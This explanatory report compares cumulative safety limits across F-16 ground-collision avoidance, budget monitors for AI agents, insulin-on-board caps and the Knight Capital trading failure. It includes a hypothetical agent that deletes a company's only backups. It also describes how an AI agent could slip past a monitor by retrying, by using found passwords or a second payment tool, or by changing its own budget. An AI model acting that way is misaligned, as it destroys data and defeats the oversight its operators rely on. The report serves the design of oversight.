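Before the Air Force installed the system, its laboratory recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. That is good evidence of reliability, though a system that failed about once in 560 recoveries would still have a 5% chance of completing that many without a failure.

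Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli division repeated these figures as minimums in December 2026, when announcing that Israel would install the system on its F-16s. The Air Force had counted 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved by 2022, so either the system has saved no more F-16s in the four years since or nobody has updated the count. In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service.

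A count of saves does not give a success rate, because it omits any crashes that the system failed to prevent. The individual cases are still persuasive, because cockpit recordings can show whether the pilot or the software flew the recovery. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy's Super Hornets have so far had only a system that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground, and that the Navy now plans to install the automatic version.

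### The same rule for a running total

The switching rule also applies to a budget. Let B be the budget, S the running total and h = B − S what remains. The limit holds as long as h is not negative. Suppose for now that the fallback is to refuse further actions, and that refusing adds nothing to the running total. Then every state within the budget is recoverable, and the rule allows an action only if its charge is at most h.

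The monitor must check what the total would be after the proposed action. If a refund agent has a budget of $5,000 and has paid out $4,900, a monitor that stops the agent only once the total reaches $5,000 will still allow a $500 refund, bringing the total to $5,400.

A stricter version allows each action to use only a fixed fraction of what remains. Choose a number α between 0 and 1, and require each charge c to satisfy

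c ≤ α · h.

After the action, the remaining budget is h − c, which is at least (1 − α) · h. Repeating this for n actions from a starting budget of B leaves at least

(1 − α)ⁿ · B.

This is always more than zero, so the total stays below B for ever, however many actions the agent takes.

Control engineers call this a barrier condition. They choose a function h that is positive within the permitted region and zero at its edge, and they limit how quickly it may fall. In discrete steps, the next value of h minus the current one must be at least −α · h. Because h is small near the edge, the system may approach the edge only slowly. The literature that Jäger and colleagues review uses such functions to correct the commands of physical machines, but the same arithmetic applies to money.

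With a budget of $5,000 and α = 0.1, an agent that always takes the largest permitted action would proceed like this:

| Action | Largest permitted charge | Running total afterwards | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $500.00 | $500.00 | $4,500.00 |
| 2nd | $450.00 | $950.00 | $4,050.00 |
| 3rd | $405.00 | $1,355.00 | $3,645.00 |
| 10th | $193.71 | $3,256.61 | $1,743.39 |
| 50th | $2.86 | $4,974.23 | $25.77 |

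An agent that pays only $50 refunds could make 91 of them, for a total of $4,550, before the condition stopped it. The remaining $450 would then permit at most $45 per refund, so a person would have to handle the next $50 refund. An ordinary budget check would have let the agent make all 100 refunds.

Both the ordinary check and the stricter condition keep the total within the budget, but the stricter condition has the main advantage of tolerating errors in the estimates. With α = 0.1, an action's true effect can be up to ten times the estimate without exceeding the budget, as long as the monitor records the true effect before the next action. The condition also helps if several agents read the same total at once, as in the races that Khan reproduced, because ten simultaneous actions that each use at most a tenth of the remaining budget cannot exceed it. Both benefits use the same margin,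 so a system cannot rely fully on both at once.

The condition does not limit how fast the agent acts, so fifty actions could use up nearly the whole budget within a minute. To prevent this, the operator can apply the condition to the total charge per hour instead of to each action. The agent could then pay out at most $500 in the first hour, $450 in the second and so on.

### When the fallback costs something

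An agent can refuse a refund at no cost, but many other jobs are expensive to abandon partway. Suppose an agent has a budget of $5,000 to move a shop's database to a new provider, and restoring the old database would cost $600 if the agent stopped midway. The agent has spent $4,300 and proposes a step that costs $300. The ordinary check allows the step because $700 remains. If the move then fails, only $400 is left, and the $600 restoration brings the total to $5,200.

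The solution is to subtract the cost of the fallback, F, from the start:

h = B − S − F.

In the example, h is $100, so the monitor refuses the step and restores the old database. The total ends at $4,900. If the monitor also applies the barrier condition with α = 0.1, the first step may cost at most 0.1 · ($5,000 − $600) = $440.

The cost of the fallback can change from step to step. If a step costs $100 and makes restoration $200 more expensive, it reduces h by $300, and the monitor should charge that amount. A step that completes the move makes restoration unnecessary and frees the $600. The monitor should release this money only after confirming that the step succeeded, because a failed final step costs money and restoration must still be paid for.

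Some costs continue even when the agent does nothing. Ten rented servers at $2 an hour each cost $20 an hour. If only a person may shut them down, and that person might take twelve hours to respond, the reserve has to include $240. These charges are like the distance the car travels between the decision to brake and the moment it stops.

### Attaching the safety case to the monitor

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. Developers replace AI models often, so it would be convenient if the safety case covered only the monitor and the fallback and stayed valid for any model. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically when this is possible. The "generator" is whatever proposes the actions, which may be a language model.

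Many monitors test each proposed action separately and accept a small rate of error. Wan and colleagues show that this fails when the generator can try again. If a monitor wrongly admits 5% of bad actions, and the errors are independent, a generator that proposes ten bad actions has a 40% chance of getting at least one through, and one that proposes fifty has a 92% chance. The generator doesn't need to be malicious, since AI agents routinely retry after a refusal. Retrying doesn't help if the errors are perfectly correlated, but a safety case can't assume that without evidence.

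Their alternative has three conditions. First, the monitor determines a set of permitted actions and keeps the probability low that the set contains *any* bad action, so it does not matter which action the generator picks or how often it tries. Second, the generator can act only through the monitor. Third, engineers have verified in advance that the fallback works from any state the permitted actions can lead to.

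Under these conditions, the probability of a violation in a run is at most the sum of the monitor's error probabilities at each decision, plus the probability that the advance verification was wrong. The bound holds even if someone replaces the generator with a hostile one mid-run. A bad generator causes the fallback to take over more often, which makes the system less useful but not less safe.

The errors in this sum accumulate just as refunds do. With an error probability of 0.1% per decision, the bound reaches 50% after 500 decisions. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend that the monitor apply a fixed rule, so that the only uncertainty is in its estimate of the current state. They also recommend that a single guarantee cover that estimate for the whole run.

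A budget check fits this recommendation if the charges are exact. The permitted set contains every action with a charge of at most α · h, and rewording a $200 refund does not change its charge. The check fits much less well if another AI model estimates the charge from a description of the action, because each new wording gives the agent another chance at a low estimate.

The condition that rules out bypasses is hard to meet for software agents. An agent that finds a password or a second payment tool has a route around the monitor. Wan and colleagues also count it as a bypass if the monitor skips its check whenever the generator reports high confidence. Their proof covers one monitor on one route, so an agent that acts through many services, each with its own checks, would need a new analysis.

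### Checking that the mission can still succeed

Most runtime assurance for vehicles aims to prevent collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) adds a check on whether the car can still complete its mission, which means passing required checkpoints, staying out of restricted areas and reaching the goal within the remaining fuel budget. Before each command, the monitor predicts several steps ahead. If any predicted state is unsafe or makes the mission impossible, the monitor rejects the command and the car slows down in its lane instead.

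They tested this in a driving simulator, deliberately inserting faulty commands, with 108 runs for each kind of monitor:

| What the monitor checks | Missions completed | Detection rate for infeasible missions | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Driving safety only (Simplex) | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Current state of the mission | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Predicted driving safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

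The Simplex monitor worked as designed, but it had no information about the mission. The last two rows make a more instructive comparison. The monitor that checked only the mission's current state detected many of the faults and intervened far more often, yet the car completed no more missions than it did without a monitor. This monitor often intervened after the damage to the mission was done, which is the same mistake as braking at 75 metres.

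The improvement to 73% is much larger than the margin of error of about nine points. However, Tsai and Hariri inserted exactly the kinds of faults that their monitor looks for, and a quarter of the missions still failed. Exhausting the budget was only one of three kinds of fault, and the published averages combine all three, so the experiment does not show how well the budget check works by itself.

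### What carries over to software agents

The F-16 software can predict a recovery because aircraft obey well-understood physics and the terrain is fixed and mapped. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real system deviates significantly from that model. An agent's spending can be modeled by simple addition, which is reliable if the prices are accurate. Most other effects of software actions have no comparable model.

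*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that has to free up disk space. It finds a folder of backups named "active", takes this to mean backups still in progress, and deletes the contents. They were the only copies from which the company could have restored its database. The command was well formed and the agent had permission to run it. A limit on the number of deletions would not have prevented the loss, because a single deletion caused it.

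Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies here. Suppose an action is safe in one situation and unsafe in another, and the monitor has the same information in both. Whatever rule it uses, if the monitor approves the action 95% of the time when the action is safe, it must also approve it 95% of the time when the action is unsafe. In the backup example, the company could keep its live backups where the agent can't reach them, or allow only actions that are harmless in both situations, such as moving the files to other storage. Otherwise, the monitor has to refuse the action and use the fallback.

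Better information would help, but it may be hard to get. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues propose in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use language models and similar systems. The models would help build an explicit description of the surroundings, and separate software would check commands against it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions also introduce errors into this description. A monitor that relies on the description can then approve a dangerous command because of the same error that led the model to propose it.

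Many of a software agent's actions can wait, which is an advantage over a jet in a dive, where a decision is needed within seconds. A refund, for example, can usually sit in a queue until morning. The F-16 system intervenes at the last moment because an unnecessary takeover is dangerous. A monitor for refunds can intervene much earlier, because a mistaken intervention only delays the customer's refund.

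This advantage disappears when an agent is partway through a job that is harmful to leave unfinished. The F-16's recovery works from almost any position because climbing away from the ground is nearly always safe. Stopping an agent is not as reliably safe. An agent that halts halfway through a payroll run has paid some employees and not others, and one that halts while moving a database may leave customers writing to both copies. Some proposals for agents therefore attach a safe substitute to individual actions. Where no substitute exists, the monitor should treat the whole job as one action. It should let the agent begin only if the remaining budget covers the worst-case effect of finishing or undoing the job, and should not interrupt the agent when stopping would do more harm than either.

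## Automated insulin delivery: limiting the sum of many small doses

A person with type 1 diabetes produces no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, so their insulin pump can't be switched off for long. Too little insulin lets glucose and then acids build up in the blood, while too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can cause coma or death. A system that automates the pump must avoid both while making a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day.

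A closed-loop system, or artificial pancreas, consists of a glucose sensor, a pump and an algorithm that connects them. The pump delivers insulin under the skin at a preset background (basal) rate and can also give a larger dose at once, called a bolus. Every few minutes the algorithm reads the sensor and raises or lowers delivery. In most systems the user still announces meals and gives a bolus for them. *Closed-loop for type 1 diabetes* explains that today's insulins act too slowly for the system to handle meals without one.

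The same delay makes repeated small doses dangerous. Even fast-acting insulin takes over an hour to reach its peak effect, according to OpenAPS, an open-source design that thousands of people have used to build their own systems. Suppose glucose is high and the algorithm gives a suitable dose. Five minutes later the reading has hardly changed, so an algorithm that based doses only on glucose would keep giving the same dose. Each dose would be reasonable by itself, but by the time the first one shows up in the readings, the system may have delivered a dozen, and the insulin can't be removed.

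### Insulin on board

Designers prevent this by keeping a running total of the insulin that is still acting, which they call insulin on board. Each dose adds its full amount to the total, and that contribution then shrinks as the insulin wears off.

The following example is only an illustration and not suitable for treatment. Assume that the effect of a dose fades in a straight line over four hours. A dose of d units given t hours ago then still counts as

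d · (1 − t/4)

and after four hours it counts as nothing. Now suppose the system gives 0.5 units every five minutes, or 6 units an hour. Once it has run for four hours, 48 doses are active at any time. Their ages range evenly from new to nearly finished, so on average each counts for half, and the total levels off at about 48 · 0.5 · ½ = 12 units. That is 24 times the size of any single dose.

A cap of 5 units would stop this much earlier. If we treat the doses as a steady flow, the system has delivered 6t units after t hours, of which 0.75t² have worn off. The amount still active, 6t − 0.75t², reaches 5 units after about 57 minutes. If we count individual doses instead, the eleventh brings the active amount to 4.93 units, and the twelfth would exceed the cap.

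Once the active insulin reaches the cap, the system can give only as much as wears off. Each unit counts for half its size on average over four hours, so a cap of 5 units permits a long-run average of 2.5 units an hour. A cap of C with a duration of D permits 2C/D, and nothing but that rate limits the amount delivered over a month. This suits insulin because the danger depends on how much is acting now, so last week's doses should not count. It would be a weakness for refunds, which never wear off. Letting the count decay is justified here because the effect of the insulin wears off, but that justification does not apply to a risk score that falls with time while the danger remains.

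### The total as a constraint

Real controllers use more realistic curves. Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints*, use a model in which 54% of a dose is still on board after two hours and 18% after four. They set the limit by calculating how much insulin the patient's preset basal rate alone would keep on board, then adding 30% by day and 10% at night. For a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, the limits are about 3.3 and 2.8 units.

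When the estimated total passes the limit, or rises towards it quickly, a separate safety layer raises the controller's glucose target, which reduces insulin delivery. This layer can work with any control algorithm, like the monitors in runtime assurance. A meal bolus usually takes the total past the limit, and automatic delivery then stops until the total falls back. If glucose is still high some time after the meal (67.5 minutes for a meal with 45 grams of carbohydrate), the system raises the limit to the current total, but only once per meal.

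OpenAPS uses the total to predict where glucose will end up:

eventual glucose = current glucose − sensitivity · insulin on board

Sensitivity is how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose. If glucose is 200 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre), one unit lowers it by 50, and 2 units already given have yet to act, the predicted glucose is 100. If the target is 100, the system gives no more insulin, even though the current reading is high.

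OpenAPS also has a maximum for insulin on board, which limits how much the system may add beyond the user's own boluses. It counts only the difference from the preset basal rate, so the total is negative after a pause in delivery. The default maximum is zero, so a new system can reduce insulin or replace what it has withheld, but cannot give extra insulin for high glucose until the user sets a higher maximum.

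A later version of OpenAPS may also give very small boluses after meals. Each is at most a third of the insulin the system calculates is still needed, so two controllers acting at the same moment on the same information deliver at most two thirds of it. This is the barrier condition from the previous section with α = 1/3, applied to the insulin still needed. AAPS, an Android app based on OpenAPS, limits each such dose to the smallest of three amounts: half the insulin required, a set number of minutes' worth of basal insulin, and the amount that would bring insulin on board to its maximum.

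Commercial systems also limit the size and frequency of individual doses. Tandem's Control-IQ+ gives automatic correction boluses at most once an hour, according to the diabetes publication diaTribe. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Control-IQ+ Technology* specifies that each bolus is 60% of the calculated correction.

### Evidence from simulations and trials

Bertachi and colleagues tested their limit on simulated adults for 14 days, with three meals a day and errors of up to 15% in the carbohydrate counts. They ran the same controller with and without the limit, and counted a low-glucose event whenever glucose stayed below 70 mg/dL for at least 15 minutes.

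| Limit on insulin on board | Low-glucose events by day | Low-glucose events at night | Average daytime glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 11 | 117 |
| Fixed | 4 | 4 | 136 |
| Based on the basal rate | 4 | 0 | 143 |
| Based on the basal rate, raised after meals if needed | 3 | 0 | 140 |

Having a limit mattered far more than how it was set. The limit raised glucose during the day, though the simulated patients spent about as much time as before between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The three remaining events came from meal boluses, which the limit does not restrict. The simulation also varied how quickly each patient absorbed insulin, by up to 30%, while the controller's estimate used a single decay rate, so the limit worked despite some error in the estimate.

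The size of the improvement is less certain because the comparison removed the limit from a controller designed to have one. Nobody would recommend that controller, and one designed to work without a limit would presumably have dosed more cautiously.

Trials in people show smaller differences. Compared with usual pump treatment, an earlier version of the system with a fixed limit reduced high glucose in 20 people after a 60-gram meal without increasing the risk of low glucose. The randomized trial *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* followed 36 adults at home for 12 days with a different automated system and 12 days with an ordinary pump and sensor. Typical time below 70 mg/dL was 3.5% with the ordinary pump and 1.6% with the automated system (about 50 and 23 minutes a day). Both trials compared whole systems, so they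 can't show how much a limit on insulin on board contributed.

In the second trial, the automated system was operational 90.2% of the time. Participants depended on what the pump did without it for the remaining time, which averaged more than two hours a day.

### Instructions that expire

The original OpenAPS algorithm could not give boluses. Pumps limit the size of each bolus but generally not how often they give one, so a fault that repeated a bolus command could deliver a lethal amount. OpenAPS instead sends the pump a temporary basal rate, typically for 30 minutes. Unlike the original MCAS commands on the 737 MAX, repeated commands do not add up. The rate stays the same and only lasts slightly longer.

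The temporary rate has its own maximum, the lowest of three values: the limit set on the pump, three times the highest preset rate of the day, and four times the current preset rate. AAPS's *OpenAPS features* also lists fixed limits, such as 2 units an hour for a child and 10 for an adult, which guard against a badly chosen setting.

Because insulin wears off, a maximum rate also limits the total insulin on board. Suppose the preset rate is 1 unit an hour and the maximum is 3. If the check on insulin on board failed and a fault kept the pump at the maximum indefinitely, the extra 2 units an hour would still level off at 4 units on board in the four-hour example. OpenAPS sets the maximum rate so that the user can offset the extra insulin by eating sugar.

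If the controller loses contact with the pump, the temporary rate runs out and the pump returns to its preset rate without needing a stop command, which might not arrive. With the same numbers, if the connection fails just after a command for the maximum rate, the pump delivers at most one extra unit of insulin (2 units an hour for half an hour). OpenAPS chooses each temporary rate so that, if no further commands arrive, finishing it and then resuming the preset rate gives the best chance of keeping glucose in range.

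The same method would work for some of an AI agent's permissions. For example, an agent could rent extra servers for thirty minutes at a time, so that they shut down if the agent crashes and stops renewing them. This is safe only if the servers can shut down at any moment without harm.

### When the preset rate is unsafe

The preset rate suits a person's usual needs, but the pump may return to it when those needs are different. If glucose is already low, or a large dose is still acting, even the ordinary background insulin increases the danger. When glucose is low, OpenAPS sets the rate to zero for 30 minutes and renews this pause until glucose is rising. If the connection fails, the pause also expires, and the pump resumes delivering insulin while glucose may still be low.

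The later version of OpenAPS therefore arranges the fallback before it gives a small bolus. It calculates how long insulin delivery would have to stay at zero for glucose to recover even if the user absorbed no more of the meal. It then sets a zero rate for that long and confirms that the pump is following it before giving the bolus. This is the same precaution as setting aside the resources needed to restore a database before starting to move it.

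Switching to dosing without the sensor can also be unsafe. In March 2026 Beta Bionics issued a correction for pump software that could make this switch after receiving delayed sensor readings. According to the FDA, the US medical regulator, the pump then gave only basal insulin and the meal doses that users requested. Unless they entered glucose readings by hand, it did not reduce or suspend delivery when glucose was low. The FDA lists severe hypoglycaemia among the possible results. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reviews a trial with 26 adults on dialysis in which the one episode of severe hypoglycaemia during the closed-loop period happened while the algorithm was not running, though a single episode does not show that the algorithm's absence was the cause.

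The preset rate may even be missing. RecallCheck reproduces an FDA recall record about new and replacement pumps with a factory basal rate of 0.0 units an hour. The pumps would run at this rate without an error message, so a user who had not entered a basal rate received no basal insulin.

Stopping delivery is not a safe default either. Some Tandem Mobi pumps raised false alarms about blocked tubing and suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by October 28, 2026. A person who slept through the alarm would have gone without insulin until waking, whereas an OpenAPS pause ends by itself. Stopping makes sense when the tubing is really blocked, but the harm from a false alarm grows the longer the stop lasts.

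### How the count goes wrong

Everything above assumes that the estimate of insulin on board is roughly right, but nobody can measure the true amount during treatment. Villa-Tamayo, García-Jaramillo and colleagues (2022), in *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas*, note that even one person's response to insulin changes constantly. Suppose the insulin in the worked example acts for six hours but the system assumes four. When the estimate first reaches 5 units, the true amount is 5.2. If the system then keeps the estimate at 5, the true amount rises to about 7.5, because the system counts insulin as gone while it is still acting. Assuming a longer duration is more cautious, and the open-source app Trio requires at least five hours, according to its *OpenAPS Main Settings*.

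In the same settings, the maximum does not apply to manual boluses, so a user can push the total above it at any time. Problems also arise when the user and the algorithm rely on different counts of insulin on board. OpenAPS warns that most pumps' bolus calculators count only boluses. If the algorithm has been running a high temporary rate, the calculator leaves out that extra insulin and may recommend too large a bolus. This is one reason OpenAPS limits how much insulin it may add. Both counts would also miss a syringe injection unless the user entered it.

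The stored total can also be wrong. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod DASH(TM) Insulin Management System* (2019), a lost connection after a bolus command could make the displayed insulin on board incorrect. An AI agent faces the same uncertainty when a payment request times out. The later version of OpenAPS guards against it by comparing the pump's dosing history with the level in its insulin reservoir before giving a bolus. If the reservoir has lost 2 units, that insulin has probably gone into the user, even if the history doesn't show it.

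A fault in Medtronic's MiniMed 780G could make the pump lose its total of active insulin. Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2021) explains that the fault could occur after more than 17.1 units of boluses at the faster delivery speed, if an automatic correction came due while the pump was showing its delivery screen. The pump then restarted and showed 0.0 units of active insulin, though the user had just received a large dose. A user who trusted the display and took another bolus could overdose. The default maximum of 10 units per bolus did not prevent the fault, because several boluses together could exceed 17.1 units.

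The fault occurred only after large doses, so it erased the total when it mattered most. Automatic dosing then stayed off for about five hours, long enough for most of the insulin to wear off, so the danger came mainly from the user's own boluses. Medtronic had received no reports of serious harm by January 2021. It told users to check their dosing history before giving another bolus.

Even a perfect count of insulin doses does not help if the glucose reading is wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019) reports that a patient needed medical treatment after a home-built system gave an overdose following repeated false readings of high glucose. It was unclear whether the glucose values or the software were at fault. The FDA said the patient had combined an illegally marketed sensor with an unauthorized dosing system.

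A cap on insulin on board would limit an overdose of this kind to the size of the cap, but that may still be too much. If one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, 5 unneeded units would lower it by up to 250 mg/dL, far more than a person with a normal level can lose. The cap has to be small enough for the user to offset all of it by eating. Users can only do this while awake, which is a good reason to set a lower cap at night, as Bertachi and colleagues did.

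## Knight Capital: four million trades and a rule on total exposure

On August 1, 2012, a program at the US stockbroker Knight Capital sent orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes without keeping count of how much it had already traded. It was trying to fill 212 small orders from customers. By the time Knight stopped it, the program had made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million.

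*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the failure in detail. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings. Since July 2011, a federal rule had required brokers to limit their total exposure automatically. Knight had many controls that morning, but nothing connected its total exposure to the program that sent the orders.

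### How the router lost its count

The program was an order router named SMARS. It received customers' orders, known as parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. An order to buy 1,000 shares might become ten orders for 100 shares each. Such a router has to track how many shares it has already bought, or it will keep buying.

An older function in SMARS, called Power Peg, originally kept this count. It added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was full, so the size of the customer's order served as a cumulative limit. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step earlier in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After the move, Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was full.

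In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors, due to start on August 1. Knight's new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the code in stages on July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

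On August 1, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders no matter how many had already been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but that information never reached SMARS.

On average, each customer order led to about 19,000 trades totaling 1.9 million shares. Knight ended up with unwanted positions in 154 stocks. It owned about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of them (a long position) and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74 (a short position). Its trading also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the volume during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%.

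### Why the existing controls did not act

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., after SMARS had begun to process some orders for early trading. An internal system started emailing a group of employees about an error described as "Power Peg disabled", and it sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them. To understand the messages, employees would also have had to recognize the name Power Peg, a function that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

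Knight checked orders for errors at several points before they reached SMARS. These checks could not help, because the 212 orders were valid and the error arose afterwards, when SMARS split them. SMARS had a price limit that kept orders within 9.5% of the best quoted price, but it did not apply to orders like these, which arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. Even if it had applied, it would not have counted the trades. The SEC suggests comparing the orders that leave the router with those that enter it, which would have restored the count that Knight disabled in 2005.

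Knight's most useful control was a $2 million limit on its "33 Account". This account temporarily held several kinds of positions, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order, so the excess trades collected there. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions grew to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. At a steady pace, that is about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit within the first second.

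The limit was on the gross position, which adds the long and short sides together. This was the right choice because the two sides do not reliably cancel when they are in different stocks. The shares a firm owns can fall while the ones it has to buy back rise. The net position, long minus short, was only about $350 million at the end, so a limit on net exposure would not have captured most of the problem.

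Knight's main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. It could not stop orders and did not issue alerts. It also did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. At high volumes, its figures were late and inaccurate. Senior employees saw a large volume building up in the 33 Account when the market opened, but the account mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new positions came from.

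Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups had some strategies that shut down when their losses passed a limit. But when Knight reviewed its compliance with the new federal rule, it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to generate prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send faulty orders.

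### A recovery that spread the fault

Knight's technicians looked for the cause while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. New orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg there too.

The technicians restored the old software, which is a common response to a faulty update and often works. But the old code had presumably been harmless for years only because no orders set the flag. On August 1 orders did set it, so the restored software received orders that it could not handle safely.

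Nobody at Knight had verified that the old version would work as a fallback under these conditions. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have been much safer, because it would have stopped the orders whatever was causing them. It would have delayed customers' orders, and Knight's existing positions would still have gained or lost value, but Knight would have stopped adding to them. SMARS handled roughly 1% of trading in listed US shares, so the market could have functioned without it for an hour.

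Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a malfunctioning system. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, so diagnosing the fault while the system was still running was expensive. In an emergency like this, it makes sense to stop the system first and look for the cause afterwards.

### What the Market Access Rule requires

The federal rule is Rule 15c3-5, usually known as the Market Access Rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) contains the rule's text and reasoning. Only brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, but many let customers trade directly under the broker's identifier. With "naked" access, the customer's orders reached the exchange without passing through any of the broker's checks. One estimate put naked access at 38% of daily US share trading.

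The rule requires automated checks before an order leaves the firm, and these have to cover two kinds of risk:

- **Total exposure.** The broker must set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading. It must reject any order that would exceed them.
- **Faulty orders.** The broker must reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, whether it judges them singly or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates.

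The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial checks. It may buy the software from another company, but that company must be independent of the customer, and only the broker may change the limits. The SEC reasons that a customer who controlled the checks would be policing itself. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that can change its own budget.

A customer's limit covers all trading venues together. If the limit is $1 million and the customer can trade at five venues, the broker may set a limit of $200,000 at each. The broker may not then raise the limit at one venue because the customer hasn't used the limit at another. This keeps the total within $1 million without a shared counter, but a customer who trades at only one venue can use only a fifth of the total limit.

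The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive signed such a certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure. Because of a drafting error, the certificate said only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

### Passing the size check and failing the total

The SEC illustrates the danger with a malfunctioning program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. Each order is worth $6,000, which no reasonable size check would reject. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

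Now suppose the broker also has a total limit of $10 million. How much gets through depends on what the broker counts:

| Check | First order refused | Value of orders sent by then |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million per order | None | $720 million in two minutes |
| $10 million in total, counting orders sent | 1,667th, after 1.7 seconds | $10 million |
| $10 million in total, counting completed trades reported five seconds late | 6,667th, after 6.7 seconds | $40 million |
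| $10 million in total, counting each order at 10% of its value | 16,667th, after 16.7 seconds | $100 million |

The third row assumes that every order leads to a trade immediately. During the five-second delay, the program sends another $30 million of orders that the broker has not yet counted. The SEC therefore decided that brokers should count orders when they send them instead of waiting for the trades. The equivalent for an AI agent is to reserve the maximum cost of an action before it starts. Mohammadi's simulations, covered later, compare checks made before a loss with checks made after it.

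Some commenters objected that counting every order in full exaggerates the risk, because certain trading strategies cancel most of their orders. The SEC accepted this and lets brokers discount unfilled orders if a reasonable model supports it. The discount is dangerous because a malfunction can change the percentage of orders that go through, as the last row shows. If a model based on normal trading estimates 10%, but all the orders go through before the broker can correct the estimate, the broker's exposure is ten times the limit. The SEC requires brokers to keep checking the accuracy of such models, but this helps little in the first seconds of a new kind of fault.

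Knight's position limits, where it had them, did not count outstanding orders. If Knight had set a total limit of $100 million on unwanted positions of this kind, SMARS would have reached it in about 41 seconds at its average pace. Knight's loss was about 7% of its gross position, so a $100 million position would have cost it about $7 million. This is a rough estimate, and the loss might well have been lower because a smaller position would have moved prices less.

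### Limits that people raised or set too high

The case against Knight was the SEC's first under the rule, although WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that two exchanges had already brought their own actions. Knight's $12 million penalty was small next to the $460 million it lost, so a broker's potential losses should be a stronger reason than penalties to have good controls.

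Morgan Stanley had the kind of total limit that Knight lacked, but the limit failed. The SEC's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (2014) describes trades by David Miller, who worked at Rochdale Securities, a small broker. On October 25, 2012, a customer purportedly asked Miller to buy 1,625 Apple shares, and he bought 1,625,000. He planned to share the profit if the price rose and to call the order a mistake if it fell. About $525 million of the purchases went through Morgan Stanley, where Rochdale had a daily limit of $200 million.

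Morgan Stanley's software would have blocked any order above this limit. Its employees raised the limit to $500 million at 12:39 p.m. and to $750 million at 3:23 p.m., after brief conversations. Miller had not asked for either increase and did not know he was near the limit. The employee dealing with him requested both increases after checking with him that the orders were not mistakes. Both times the recorded reason was "trading style", an option in a drop-down menu.

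Miller's orders also set off 20 single-order alerts, 19 of them for exceeding $10 million. Employees released each flagged order within seconds. When they raised the total limit for the second time, they did not consider the earlier increase or the alerts. One supervisor thought the limits existed mainly to catch typing errors. Rochdale lost $5.3 million and later closed, and Morgan Stanley paid a $4 million penalty.

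Letting employees raise a limit is useful when a customer has a good reason to trade more than usual. But Morgan Stanley gave its employees no criteria for deciding, and it produced no record of ever having refused an increase. A limit offers little protection if employees raise it whenever someone is about to exceed it. The firm already required a second supervisor to confirm each increase, so another approval would probably not have helped much. The supervisors needed information such as the customer's finances, its usual volume and the increases already granted that day.

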